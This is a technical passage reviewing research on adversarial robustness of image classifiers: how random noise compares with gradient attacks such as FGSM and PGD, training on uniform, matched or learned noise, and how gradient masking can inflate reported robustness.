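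A flat boundary model predicts the general size of the gap but not the exact flip rates. On CIFAR-10, the theorem's bound allows essentially no flips at five times the attack's length, but the experiment found 2.57%. One likely reason is that the attack did not find the shortest successful perturbation. Sutton and colleagues searched for the smallest successful size along a single adversarial direction. If the boundary is closer in another direction, the noise is more than five times as long as the true distance to the boundary. On Fashion MNIST, the noise flipped fewer images than the flat model predicts. With a flat boundary at a tenth of the noise's length, about one draw in 400 would cause a flip, so 2,000 draws per image should flip more than 99% of the images, but they flipped 57.43%. Boundaries that curve away from the image could explain the lower rate.

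### A fixed ratio for linear classifiers

The gap has a precise form when the classifier is linear. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compare two average lengths. Adversarial robustness is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label, averaged over images. Noise robustness is the largest length at which no more than a share η of random perturbations changes the label, again averaged over images. For a linear classifier and η below 1/12, they prove that

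√d / √(2 ln(2/η)) ≤ noise robustness / adversarial robustness ≤ √d / √(1 − 12η)

With η at 1%, the ratio lies between 0.31√d and 1.07√d. It doesn't depend on the weights of the classifier or on the images.

One test used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples, on handwritten 4s and 5s scaled so that every image had length 1. Its adversarial robustness was 0.08 and its noise robustness was 0.97, so the noise had to be nearly as long as the image. The ratio is about 12, which agrees with the normal approximation. For an image of 784 pixels, √784 = 28, and dividing by 2.33, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 1% tail, gives 12.0.

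The gap remained with curved boundaries. The two figures were 0.19 and 2.15 for a degree-two polynomial classifier and 0.24 and 2.51 for a degree-three one, so the second was still about 10 or 11 times the first. These are small problems and old classifiers, but they show the scaling more clearly than deep networks do.

### How many corners fool the classifier

FGSM and random-sign noise both produce corners of the hypercube, so one can also ask what share of the 2ᵈ corners would change the label. Direct sampling can't measure this share if it is very small. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) uses an indirect measure called adversarial sparsity. The method picks a random corner and a random order of the pixels, then uses PGD to set the values of the first m pixels while the rest keep their random signs. The sparsity is the smallest m at which the attack succeeds,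 averaged over 100 random corners and orders. A high value means that fooling perturbations are rare.

For an undefended network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the sparsity was 56.8, meaning the attack needed to control fewer than 2% of the 3,072 pixel values, with random noise in the rest. For adversarially trained networks, the sparsity was between 202 and 277. This range covers only the images that the attack could still get misclassified, which are the hardest to defend. Among these networks, the one with the highest robust accuracy had the lowest sparsity.

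Estimating the share of corners that fool the classifier from the sparsity requires assuming that those corners lie at random places on the cube. Olivier and Raj show that, under this assumption, the sparsity varies roughly like d − log₂k, where k is the number of corners that fool the classifier. The share k/2ᵈ is then about 2⁻⁵⁷, or one corner in 10¹⁷, for the undefended network and between about 10⁻⁶¹ and 10⁻⁸³ for the adversarially trained ones.

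However, fooling corners probably cluster. If a perturbation fools the classifier, it usually still does after a few of its signs are changed. The linear model with equal gradient magnitudes is an extreme case, since all the fooling corners lie on one side of a plane. In that model, a sparsity of 56.8 corresponds to a margin of about 1.7% of FGSM's budget, or 0.93 standard deviations of random-sign noise, and about one corner in six fools the classifier. At a sparsity of 202, about one corner in 8,000 does, and at 277, about one in three million.

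The same measurement can give one in six or one in 10¹⁷, and sparsity alone doesn't determine which. The linear figure suggests that the earlier example, where the margin is a tenth of the budget, may describe a somewhat robust network better than an undefended one. At ε = 8/255, an undefended network can have images so close to its boundary that ordinary noise pushes some of them across. Noise becomes uninformative once the margin is several standard deviations wide, which is still a small fraction of the distance the attack can cover.

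A lower share of fooling corners also does not necessarily raise robust accuracy. Olivier and Raj give the example of a defence that removes 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every image. Its robust accuracy would still be zero, because an attack needs only one of the perturbations that remain. They found a milder case in practice, where the data augmentation scheme RICAP raised the sparsity of an otherwise undefended network from 56.8 to 105 but left its robust accuracy at 0%.

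### Noise with the attack's mean and spread

If the histogram affects a linear loss only through its mean and variance, noise with the same mean and variance as an attack is nearly as good a control as histogram-matched noise. Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023) compared attacks with such noise in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*. They ran DLFuzz, a testing tool that searches for perturbations that mislead a network and activate many of its units, on the ImageNet network VGG-16. For each perturbation it found, they added Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation to the same image.

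They then compared heatmaps, which show the areas of the image that matter most to each layer of the network. In every layer, the attack changed the clean image's heatmap more, on average, than the matched noise did. The noise had the same typical length as the attack, so the difference probably comes from how the pixel changes were arranged.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its design suggests, because Renkhoff and colleagues report changes in heatmaps but not how often the matched noise changed the label, and because DLFuzz optimises a different objective from PGD. Oddly, perturbations shrunk to a quarter of their size disturbed the heatmaps about as much as perturbations enlarged two or four times, whereas a linear model would predict that the disturbance grows steadily with perturbation size. Renkhoff and colleagues do not explain this result.

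### How far PGD leaves the first gradient

The linear model assumes that one gradient describes the whole ball. If it did, PGD would keep moving in the direction of its first step. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured how far PGD turns from that direction. They attacked pretrained networks on ImageNet images in a Euclidean ball of radius 0.25 and saved the perturbations for six networks, with 100 correctly classified images for each. They split every perturbation into a component along the first gradient and a component perpendicular to it.

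They also sorted the 600 images by how much PGD had gained over a single gradient step. The part of the PGD perturbation at right angles to the first gradient had a median length of 0.46 of the radius in the third with the smallest gain, 0.85 in the middle third and 0.88 in the top third. If these perturbations use the full radius, these lengths correspond to angles of about 28°, 58° and 61° from the first gradient.

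Nearly all the extra damage came from this turn. When Huang and colleagues removed the right-angle part from each perturbation, the shortened perturbation was slightly weaker than a single step on typical images. With the turn included, PGD's median gain over the single step ranged from 14% of the linear model's predicted effect in the lowest third to 75% in the highest. The model also overestimated the single step's effect for about 93% of the image and network pairs in their larger record.

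The turn matters most for images that are hard to attack. Of the 378 images that the model still classified correctly after a ten-step attack, it misclassified 142 after a 200-step attack. The ten-step perturbations of those 142 already had a median right-angle part of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for the images it classified correctly after both attacks.

Random noise is still a poor substitute for an attack. In an ImageNet-sized space, a random direction has a cosine with the gradient of about 0.003 in magnitude, so the two are almost exactly at 90°. PGD's perturbation, at 61°, has a cosine of nearly 0.5, almost 200 times as large. The part of that perturbation at right angles to the gradient isn't random either, because PGD builds it from the gradients at the points it passes through. The linear calculation therefore captures most of the difference between noise and a one-step attack, but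 it understates what a longer attack can do. The measurements come from Euclidean attacks on networks that were mostly not trained for robustness. For four robust networks in the same paper, increasing the attack from ten steps to 200 did not reduce accuracy further, so the turn away from the gradient may matter less for them.

### The link between noise errors and the nearest error

Ford and colleagues (2019) object to treating robustness to noise and robustness to attacks as separate, because a classifier's error rate under noise is linked to the distance from an input to the nearest error. If so, fewer errors under noise should mean a greater distance to the nearest error, and training with noise could be a reasonable way to improve robustness to attacks.

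If the decision boundary is flat and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel pushes an image across it with probability p, the image's distance to the boundary is exactly σ · z, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. This is equivalent to the fixed ratio between adversarial robustness and noise robustness that Fawzi and colleagues prove for linear classifiers. Their three support vector machines follow the same relation. From the linear one to the cubic one, adversarial robustness tripled and noise robustness rose by a factor of 2.6.

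Part of the link between errors under noise and nearby errors holds for boundaries of any shape. If Gaussian noise around an image lands on errors with probability p < ½, at least half of the noisy images lie within σ · z of an error, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the minimum growth in a region's probability as its edges move outwards. With p = 1%, that distance is 2.33σ, whereas the noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 55σ. A classifier with visible errors under noise can therefore be expected to have errors nearby too. But nearby errors don't guarantee frequent errors under noise, because a thin region of errors can lie very close to an image and random noise will almost never land in it. Olivier and Raj cite a 2022 paper by Robey and colleagues in which robustness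 to random perturbations and robustness to attacks were largely uncorrelated.

Even where the error rate under random noise exactly determines the distance to the decision boundary, lowering that rate adds little robustness to attacks at the values of ε in question. For random-sign noise of size ε on CIFAR-10, assuming a flat boundary and equal gradient magnitudes, an error rate of 1% puts the boundary at a distance of 2.33ε, which an attack reaches with 4% of its budget. If training cuts the error rate to one in a million, the attack needs 9% of its budget, and at one in a billion it needs 11%. This ten-million-fold reduction in errors less than triples the distance, and no feasible number of random draws would detect the later reductions.

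These figures grow in proportion to the strength of the noise. If the boundary were just beyond the reach of the full attack, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 24ε to cause errors in 1% of draws, which is often enough to learn from. At ε = 8/255, that is 0.75 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and little of the picture would remain visible.

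## Training on independent noise, uniform or matched to the attack

Random noise almost never pushes an image across a boundary that an attack reaches easily. Training on noise could still help, because training lowers the average loss, and noise changes the loss a little on every image even when the predicted label stays the same. The size of this change depends mainly on the variance of the noise and very little on the rest of its histogram.

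### What noise adds to the loss

For a small perturbation, the loss near an image x is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ + ½ Σⱼₖ Hⱼₖδⱼδₖ

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a d × d table of second derivatives. The entry Hⱼₖ is the rate at which the gradient at pixel j changes as the value of pixel k increases.

Suppose the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, with mean zero and variance σ². On average, the first sum is zero because each δⱼ has mean zero. In the second sum, the terms with two different pixels also average to zero, because those pixels vary independently. Only the terms with j = k remain, and δⱼ² averages to σ², so

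E[L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation* (2019) derives this expansion for any small zero-mean noise with independent, identically distributed entries, and *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) gives the Gaussian case. The analysis goes back to a 1995 paper by Bishop.

Uniform noise on [−ε, ε], with variance ε²/3, adds (ε²/6) · tr(H) to the loss. Random-sign noise, with variance ε², adds (ε²/2) · tr(H), three times as much. To second order, uniform noise widened to ±1.73ε has the same effect as random-sign noise.

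The shape of the histogram affects only the third-order and higher terms of the expansion. The third-order term depends on skewness, which Cha and colleagues found to be close to zero in PGD noise. At fourth order, the shape affects only the terms in which a single pixel appears four times. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 such terms, compared with 4.7 million pairs of different pixels whose terms depend only on the variance. Shape could still matter if a few individual pixels dominated the curvature of the loss, or if the noise were too large for the expansion to hold.

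The expansion can fail quite early as the noise grows. Many networks use piecewise-linear units, whose outputs have kinks but no curvature between them. The Hessian at x does not capture these kinks, and long noise vectors cross many of them.

### What the trace penalises

If p is the probability of the correct label, differentiating the cross-entropy loss −ln p twice gives

tr(H) = ‖g‖₂² − tr(∇²p)/p

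where ∇²p is the Hessian of p. The first part is the squared length of the gradient. Reducing it makes the loss less sensitive to all small changes, including those of an attack, so noise does push training in a useful direction. *Invariant backpropagation* works out a case in which p is linear in the image. The second part is then zero, and the noise is equivalent to a penalty on the gradient.

In general, the second part can be positive or negative. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) finds a similar split for squared error, into a gradient penalty and a curvature term multiplied by the prediction error. If predictions are too high or too low on average, the noise may encourage very large curvature. Bishop argued that one can drop this term because it is zero at the global minimum. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) disagrees for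 noise added to a network's weights, reporting that penalising the neglected term did harm. It is unclear whether the same holds for noise added to images.

### The penalty from an attack

FGSM raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, which also penalises large gradients. This penalty is proportional to ε, whereas the noise penalty grows with ε² and is therefore much smaller when ε is small.

The two penalties are easiest to compare in logistic regression with weights w. If m is the log-odds of the correct label, the clean loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)). Goodfellow and colleagues show that adversarial training simply subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from m:

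adversarial loss = ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

For independent noise, the expansion gives

noisy loss ≈ ln(1 + exp(−m)) + (σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖w‖₂²

Both penalties fade as the classifier becomes confident. Goodfellow and colleagues contrast this with ordinary weight decay, which penalises ‖w‖₁ regardless of the margin. On MNIST, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but even a weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong.

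Suppose a classifier has 3,072 weights of equal magnitude, an attack lowers the log-odds by 10, and an image's correct label has probability 0.9. The clean loss is 0.105. The attack adds 7.70, random-sign noise adds 0.0015, and uniform noise adds 0.0005. Switching from uniform to random-sign noise triples the added loss, but the attack still adds about 5,000 times as much.

### A fair comparison

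Noise matched to the AutoAttack histogram has a variance between 0.70ε² and ε², so its penalty is between 2.1 and 3 times that of uniform noise on [−ε, ε]. The larger penalty alone could explain a slight gain in robustness.

A fair trial would therefore compare histogram-matched noise with uniform noise of equal variance. To match the AutoAttack histogram, the uniform noise would need a limit somewhere between ±1.45ε and ±1.73ε, or between ±11.6 and ±13.9 brightness steps at ε = 8/255. Matching the variances after clipping to valid brightness would be best, since clipping can shrink the two kinds of noise by different amounts. Only a gain over this wider uniform noise would be evidence that the histogram's shape helps.

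### Random signs against FGSM on MNIST

In the earliest relevant experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, on handwritten digits. As controls for adversarial training with FGSM, they trained one network with random-sign noise and another with uniform noise.

Because an idealised FGSM has a histogram of two equal spikes at ±ε, random-sign noise is its histogram-matched noise.

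The table gives the error rates on FGSM examples, with the average confidence of the networks in their wrong answers.

| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Random-sign noise | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Random-sign noise did 4.2 percentage points better than uniform noise, which is the direction expected if matching the attack's histogram helps. But it reduced error by only 3.2 points compared with no defence, less than a twentieth of the 71.5-point reduction from adversarial training, which uses the attack itself.

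It's also unclear whether the 4.2 points came from the shape of the histogram. The random-sign noise had three times the variance of the uniform noise, and no control matched that variance by using uniform noise on a wider range, about ±0.43 for ε = 0.25. With 10,000 test images, random variation in which images were chosen would rarely produce a gap this large, but differences between training runs might. Goodfellow and colleagues report five runs for the clean error of their adversarially trained network but one figure for each noise control.

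The adversarially trained network was also larger than the original, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, which may account for some of its advantage. Its 17.9% error rate is only for FGSM, a weak attack. Examples that fooled the undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than FGSM examples computed on that network itself, which suggests that a better attack would have found more errors. The weakness of FGSM matters less for the noise-trained networks, because they already failed against it.

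Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the failure to the noise's random direction, which often makes an image easier to classify. They describe adversarial training as a search for the hard examples among the noisy ones.

### Random noise on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried random noise on a much larger problem, training Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. For adversarial training, they replaced half of each batch of 32 images with perturbed versions and drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

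They also tried training on two kinds of independent noise instead of attacks: random-sign noise, and noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5ε, cut off at ±ε. The table shows each network's accuracy on clean images and under FGSM, with ε in brightness steps. The last row is for a network trained on images perturbed by a single gradient-sign step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

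| Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Random-sign noise | 76.5% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| Cut-off bell curve | 76.6% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| Step towards least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

Training with either kind of noise slightly lowered the network's accuracy under attack at every ε, by 1.9 to 4.0 points for random signs and 2.4 to 4.9 points for the bell curve. The test set has 50,000 images, so the choice of images can't explain drops this large, but differences between training runs could explain part of them.

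Random signs again did better than the other noise, but by less than one point. Their variance was about five times that of the bell curve, which has a variance of about 0.19ε² after the cut-off. The gain could come from this higher variance or from a histogram that matches FGSM's, but it was small either way.

The network trained on FGSM itself reached 85.3% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8, well above its clean accuracy of 74.9%. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network learned to recognise the label from it. Independent noise can't leak the label because it doesn't depend on it.

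Another of their training methods used perturbations along the gradient with a Euclidean length of only ε. Taken literally, their formula makes these perturbations about 500 times shorter than random-sign noise at the usual Inception input size of 299 × 299. Against a step towards the least likely class, the network trained this way scored 44.0% at ε = 2, compared with 30.8% for an undefended network that had trained for longer. At ε = 16 it scored 22.5%, below the undefended network's 29.5%. Very short perturbations along the gradient may therefore help against small attacks, where far longer random ones did not, but the comparison is rough because the training lengths differed.

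These results all concern one-step attacks. Even training on the least-likely-class step gave almost no protection against the repeated version of that attack at ε = 16: accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

### Flat and bell-shaped noise of equal length

The two earlier trials vary length and shape together. Sutton and colleagues varied the shape while holding the length roughly constant. They retrained their two-class CIFAR-10 networks, adding fresh noise each time they used an image. For some networks, they drew the noise from a cube, where the noise at each pixel is uniform on [−a, a]. For others, they drew it uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius b. They chose a and b in pairs so that both kinds of noise had about the same average length.

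In 3,072 dimensions, a single pixel of the ball noise follows a normal distribution almost exactly. At a = 0.1 and b = 3.2, both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of about 0.058 per pixel, so the experiment compares uniform and normal per-pixel noise at nearly equal variance.

They attacked these networks as before, along a single gradient direction per image. They report results for nine pairs of classes, and the averages on the test images are below.

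| Training noise | Typical length | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Average length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Cube, a = 0.1 | 3.2 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| Ball, b = 3.2 | 3.2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| Cube, a = 0.5 | 16 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| Ball, b = 16 | 16 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| Cube, a = 1 | 32 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |
| Ball, b = 32 | 32 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

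At equal length, flat (cube) and bell-shaped (ball) noise gave nearly the same results. The attack's average success rates differed by at most 1.3 points, and the accuracies by less than one. The differences were larger for individual pairs of classes. At length 3.2, the attack on the horse-and-ship network succeeded on 85% of the images after cube noise and 95% after ball noise. At length 16, the attack on the bird-and-cat network succeeded on 98% after cube noise and 92% after ball noise. Each combination has only one reported result, so these differences may just be variation between training runs.

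Neither shape of noise made the networks much harder to attack. The longest noise lowered accuracy by about nine points, and the attack still succeeded on about 90% of the correctly classified images. The successful attacks became longer as the noise grew, but Sutton and colleagues point out that this may be a selection effect. Images near the boundary are the easiest to attack, and the less accurate networks already misclassify more of them, so the count excludes them.

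The shortest noise seems to have made the networks easier to attack, since the average size of a successful attack fell from 0.91 to 0.51. The networks may have become less robust, or the noise may have made the gradient point more directly toward the decision boundary, which would improve the attack even if the networks were no less robust. A one-step attack can't distinguish between these explanations.

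The experiment supports the prediction that variance matters more than shape, but only for flat and bell-shaped noise. It didn't test noise concentrated at ±ε, and even its smallest noise ranged up to about 25 brightness steps in each direction, three times the usual ε of 8.

### Learning the most harmful noise

In Adversarial Noise Training, Rusak and colleagues trained the classifier on noise from the pixel distribution that confuses it most. They found this distribution by search rather than by copying an attack's histogram. Because the noise adapts to the classifier, it should be at least as hard for the classifier as noise of the same length from a good fixed distribution, if the search works well.

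A small generator network transforms Gaussian noise separately at each position of the image, so the noise at different positions is independent. The three colour values at the same position can still vary together. The generator then rescales the whole perturbation to a fixed Euclidean length. Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it.

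Half of each batch stayed clean, 30% received noise from the current generator, and 20% from earlier versions so that the classifier wouldn't forget the earlier noise. Rusak and colleagues also replaced the generator three times per pass through the training data, because a single generator could get stuck on one kind of noise.

On ImageNet they set the length to 135, the average length of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel. As a control with the same average length, they also trained a classifier on that Gaussian noise. Both classifiers started from the same pretrained ResNet50.

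Before any noise training, the median length of the noise vector needed to change an image's label was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise, which fits the prediction that shape hardly matters at equal variance. The median for the learned noise was only 16.2, so the distribution of pixel changes can matter a great deal.

The learned noise could make a few very large changes, because only the brightness range limited each pixel, whereas PGD noise under the max-norm stays within ±ε. It could also shift the colour of the whole image, because its mean did not have to be zero, while the mean of PGD noise is close to zero. The colour values at one position could change together, but histogram-matched noise draws each one separately. The result for learned noise is therefore weak evidence that the smaller differences between a PGD histogram and a uniform one matter.

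Training on the learned noise improved robustness to noise more than training on Gaussian noise did. It raised the median length of Gaussian noise needed to change a label from 39.0 to 136.7, compared with 74.8 after Gaussian training. Against newly trained generators, the median rose from 15.7 to 95.4, compared with 31.8 after Gaussian training. Clean accuracy stayed at about 76% in all cases.

The gains on common corruptions were smaller. ImageNet-C is a benchmark of 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog, compression and several kinds of noise, each at five strengths. The ordinary network's accuracy was 39.2%, compared with 49.4% after Gaussian training and 51.1% after training on learned noise. Without the noise corruptions, which resemble the training data, the three figures were 42.3%, 47.1% and 47.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on Gaussian noise of a suitable size.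 Rusak and colleagues describe that size as crucial and found that a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best.

In another variant, they trained on noise sampled at random from the learned distributions. From the brief description, this seems close to training on a stored histogram. Accuracy was again 51.1% on all corruptions and 47.3% on those other than noise, almost the same as with the full method. They don't report how this variant did under attack.

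A further variant used noise that was correlated within 3 × 3 neighbourhoods. Its length was cut from 135 to 70 to keep the images about as hard to classify as with independent noise.

### Adversarial Noise Training under attack

Rusak and colleagues also attacked their classifiers, mainly to check that noise training had not made them more vulnerable. They used PGD for the max-norm and DDN, another gradient-based attack, for the Euclidean norm. The table gives robust accuracy.

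| Training | ImageNet, max-norm, ε = 0.001 | ImageNet, Euclidean, ε = 0.12 | MNIST, max-norm, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, Euclidean, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.1% | 41.1% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 28.1% | 49.0% | 73.6% | 89.2% |
| Learned noise | 28.6% | 50.1% | 76.3% | 90.4% |
| Adversarial training | 58.5% | 58.1% | – | – |

Here training on noise clearly helped against attacks, unlike in the trials with Inception v3, but Gaussian noise alone gave 87% to 95% of the gain. Learning the distribution added about one point or less on ImageNet and up to 2.7 points on MNIST. These additions are small even though the distribution adapted to the classifier throughout training. They are the best available figures for the value of the pixel distribution at equal length under a multi-step attack.

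The ImageNet attack was also extremely small. Its change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, too little for the image to store. The learned noise had a root-mean-square change of about 0.35 per pixel, roughly 350 times as large.

This size difference can explain why noise training helped. If the boundary is flat and lies just beyond the reach of the ImageNet attack, and all gradient entries have equal magnitude, noise of this size crosses the boundary in about 13% of draws, which is frequent enough to affect training. At ε = 8/255, the boundary would be about 35 standard deviations away, and the noise would never cross it in practice. The ten-point gain at ε = 0.001 is therefore no reason to expect a similar gain at the usual ε.

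The same calculation does not explain the MNIST result. The noise there was only about 3.6 times as large as ε, which would put the boundary almost eight standard deviations away. One possible explanation is that the digits are nearly black and white, so a network trained on strong noise can learn to ignore small changes in brightness. Attacks may also concentrate on fewer pixels than the equal-gradient model assumes, which would bring the boundary closer.

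### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have tested this directly by training on noise drawn from a measured PGD or AutoAttack histogram. Random-sign noise on MNIST comes closest to matching an attack's histogram, but that experiment had no equal-variance control. The experiments with an equal-length control used other distributions.

The test would take less computation than adversarial training, because it needs an attack only to collect the histogram and to evaluate the result. It would need at least three classifiers: one trained on uniform noise over [−ε, ε], one on histogram-matched noise, and one on uniform noise with the same variance as the matched noise. Random-sign noise would be a useful fourth case, since it has the largest variance possible within the same bounds. Training each classifier several times would show whether a difference of a few points, like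 the one on MNIST, is larger than chance would produce.

At an evaluation ε of 8/255, strong attacks might reduce all the noise-trained classifiers to almost zero accuracy, which would hide any difference between them. Testing at several smaller values of ε as well would show whether histogram matching has a small benefit, and whether that benefit disappears once the variances are equal. The trial should also compare fresh noise with noise that stays fixed during training, because Chernyak and colleagues report considerable robustness from a few fixed random perturbations per image.

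## Reported robustness from uniform noise and how to check it

In the trials so far, training on noise gave little or no protection at the usual ε. Chernyak and colleagues, however, trained on uniform noise without running an attack, and report robust accuracy comparable to that of adversarial training. If this holds up, uniform noise is far more useful than the linear model predicts.

### Ten fixed copies of each image

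For CIFAR-10, they added ten noisy copies of each training image to the training set, with noise drawn uniformly from [−16/255, 16/255] at every pixel. The copies stayed the same for all 700 epochs (passes through the training data). They trained five Wide-ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, each on a new draw of noise. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and with PGD in steps of 2/255, both at ε = 8/255, half the noise limit.

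The five networks averaged 91.6% accuracy on clean images and 64.1% under FGSM. Under PGD, they averaged 52.2% after 7 steps, 46.4% after 20 and 40.8% after 100. The best network kept 51.9% after 100 steps. Chernyak and colleagues compared this best network with adversarial training, which scored 45.1% and had a lower clean accuracy of 87.3%. The five-network average of 40.8% is below the adversarial training figure.

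The results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, look stronger. Networks trained with ten copies averaged 67.8% after 100 steps, compared with 47.5% for adversarial training. One copy gave 20.9%, five gave 57.1%, and a network trained with twenty reached 80.2%. Of four noise limits between 8/255 and 32/255, the smallest gave the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy (74.2% after 100 steps), and the largest made both worse.

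### Fixed noise against fresh noise

Chernyak and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noise that was redrawn every epoch. The Gaussian noise in the table has a standard deviation of 16/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 46.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Fresh uniform noise | 95.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Clean images and fresh uniform noise | 95.7% | 62.5% | 19.7% | – |
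| Clean images and fresh Gaussian noise | 95.0% | 62.0% | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| 1 fixed uniform copy | 90.0% | 50.7% | 16.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 fixed uniform copies | 90.0% | 57.8% | 30.8% | 21.8% |
| 10 fixed uniform copies | 91.6% | 64.1% | 46.4% | 40.8% |

The table omits one 100-step figure because it looks like a copying error. The published 40-step and 100-step values are both the same as those in the row above.

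Fresh and fixed uniform noise have the same distribution, so neither the histogram nor the length of the noise can explain the difference between 4.2% and 40.8%. Even if the result is genuine, it is not evidence that one distribution trains a more robust classifier than another.

Chernyak and colleagues suggest that fresh noise makes the loss vary much more during training, since the classifier almost never sees the same example twice. They found that random noise changed the loss on test images by 0.036 on average after training with fixed copies, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training. But an attack can still raise the loss sharply even when random noise barely changes it.

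Their explanation of why more copies help is harder to reconcile with these results. They describe the copies as a way to estimate the average loss over the epsilon ball, with more copies giving a better estimate. Over 700 epochs, fresh noise samples 700 points around each image, which gives a far better estimate than ten fixed points. By this explanation, fresh noise should do best, but it does much worse.

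The amount of training could explain the advantage of fixed noise. Ten copies make each epoch ten times as long. If every network trained for 700 epochs, as the paper's general settings imply, the networks with ten fixed copies processed about 350 million images and the one with fresh uniform noise alone processed 35 million. When the amounts are closer, the advantage mostly disappears. One fixed copy gave 7.8% after 100 steps, not far above the 4.2% for fresh noise, and after 20 steps it did slightly worse than clean images combined with fresh noise. Training on ten fresh copies per epoch would control for this difference.

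### How confidence can weaken an attack

A classifier exhibits gradient masking when its gradients are of little use for computing attacks. Perturbations that fool it still exist inside the ball, but PGD fails to find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially. They traced the problem to operations without a usable derivative, randomness at test time, and gradients that vanish or explode. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes that it is easy to create a model without useful gradients by accident, for instance by making the gradients too small.

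The networks trained on fixed copies add no noise at test time and have a standard architecture, so vanishing gradients are the likeliest of the three. If zᵢ is the network's score for class i, pᵢ is the probability it assigns to that class, and y is the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

where the sum covers the wrong classes. Every term shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1. Max-norm PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this matters only once floating-point arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero.

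Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 would leave every predicted label unchanged, but it could stop PGD from working. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network close to this extreme, with a gradient of zero at almost every pixel. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective. An attack that used the cross-entropy loss lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%, while an attack that used a loss unaffected by the scale of the scores lowered it to 41.2%.

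Long training on fixed images could have a similar effect. A network that sees the same copies 700 times can fit them almost perfectly, then keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. This would explain why the measured robustness rose with the number of copies, but it remains a guess because Chernyak and colleagues don't report scores or gradient sizes.

### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

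- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

The first two signs appear in the MNIST results, where Chernyak and colleagues trained with uniform noise up to ±0.3 and attacked at ε = 0.3. Accuracy was 99.49% both on clean images and under 100-step PGD. FGSM lowered it to 98.89%, and PGD examples transferred from the other networks in the set of five lowered it to 98.40%. With a single copy, PGD was stronger than FGSM, as is usual, and accuracy was 50.6% under PGD and 69.8% under FGSM. At least part of the apparent gain from extra copies on MNIST therefore comes from a failing attack. The step size may have contributed, because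 100 steps of 1/255 add up to 0.39, less than the 0.6 needed to cross from −0.3 to +0.3.

On CIFAR-10, both signs are absent, since PGD was stronger than FGSM and transferred attacks were weaker than direct ones. Accuracy was 65.2% under attacks transferred from the other networks in the set and 73.9% under attacks transferred from an adversarially trained network. Chernyak and colleagues report neither an unlimited attack nor a random search for errors. The fifth sign is present in a mild form, because accuracy falls steadily up to ε = 5/255 and more slowly after that, while the accuracy of adversarially trained networks keeps falling at about the same rate.

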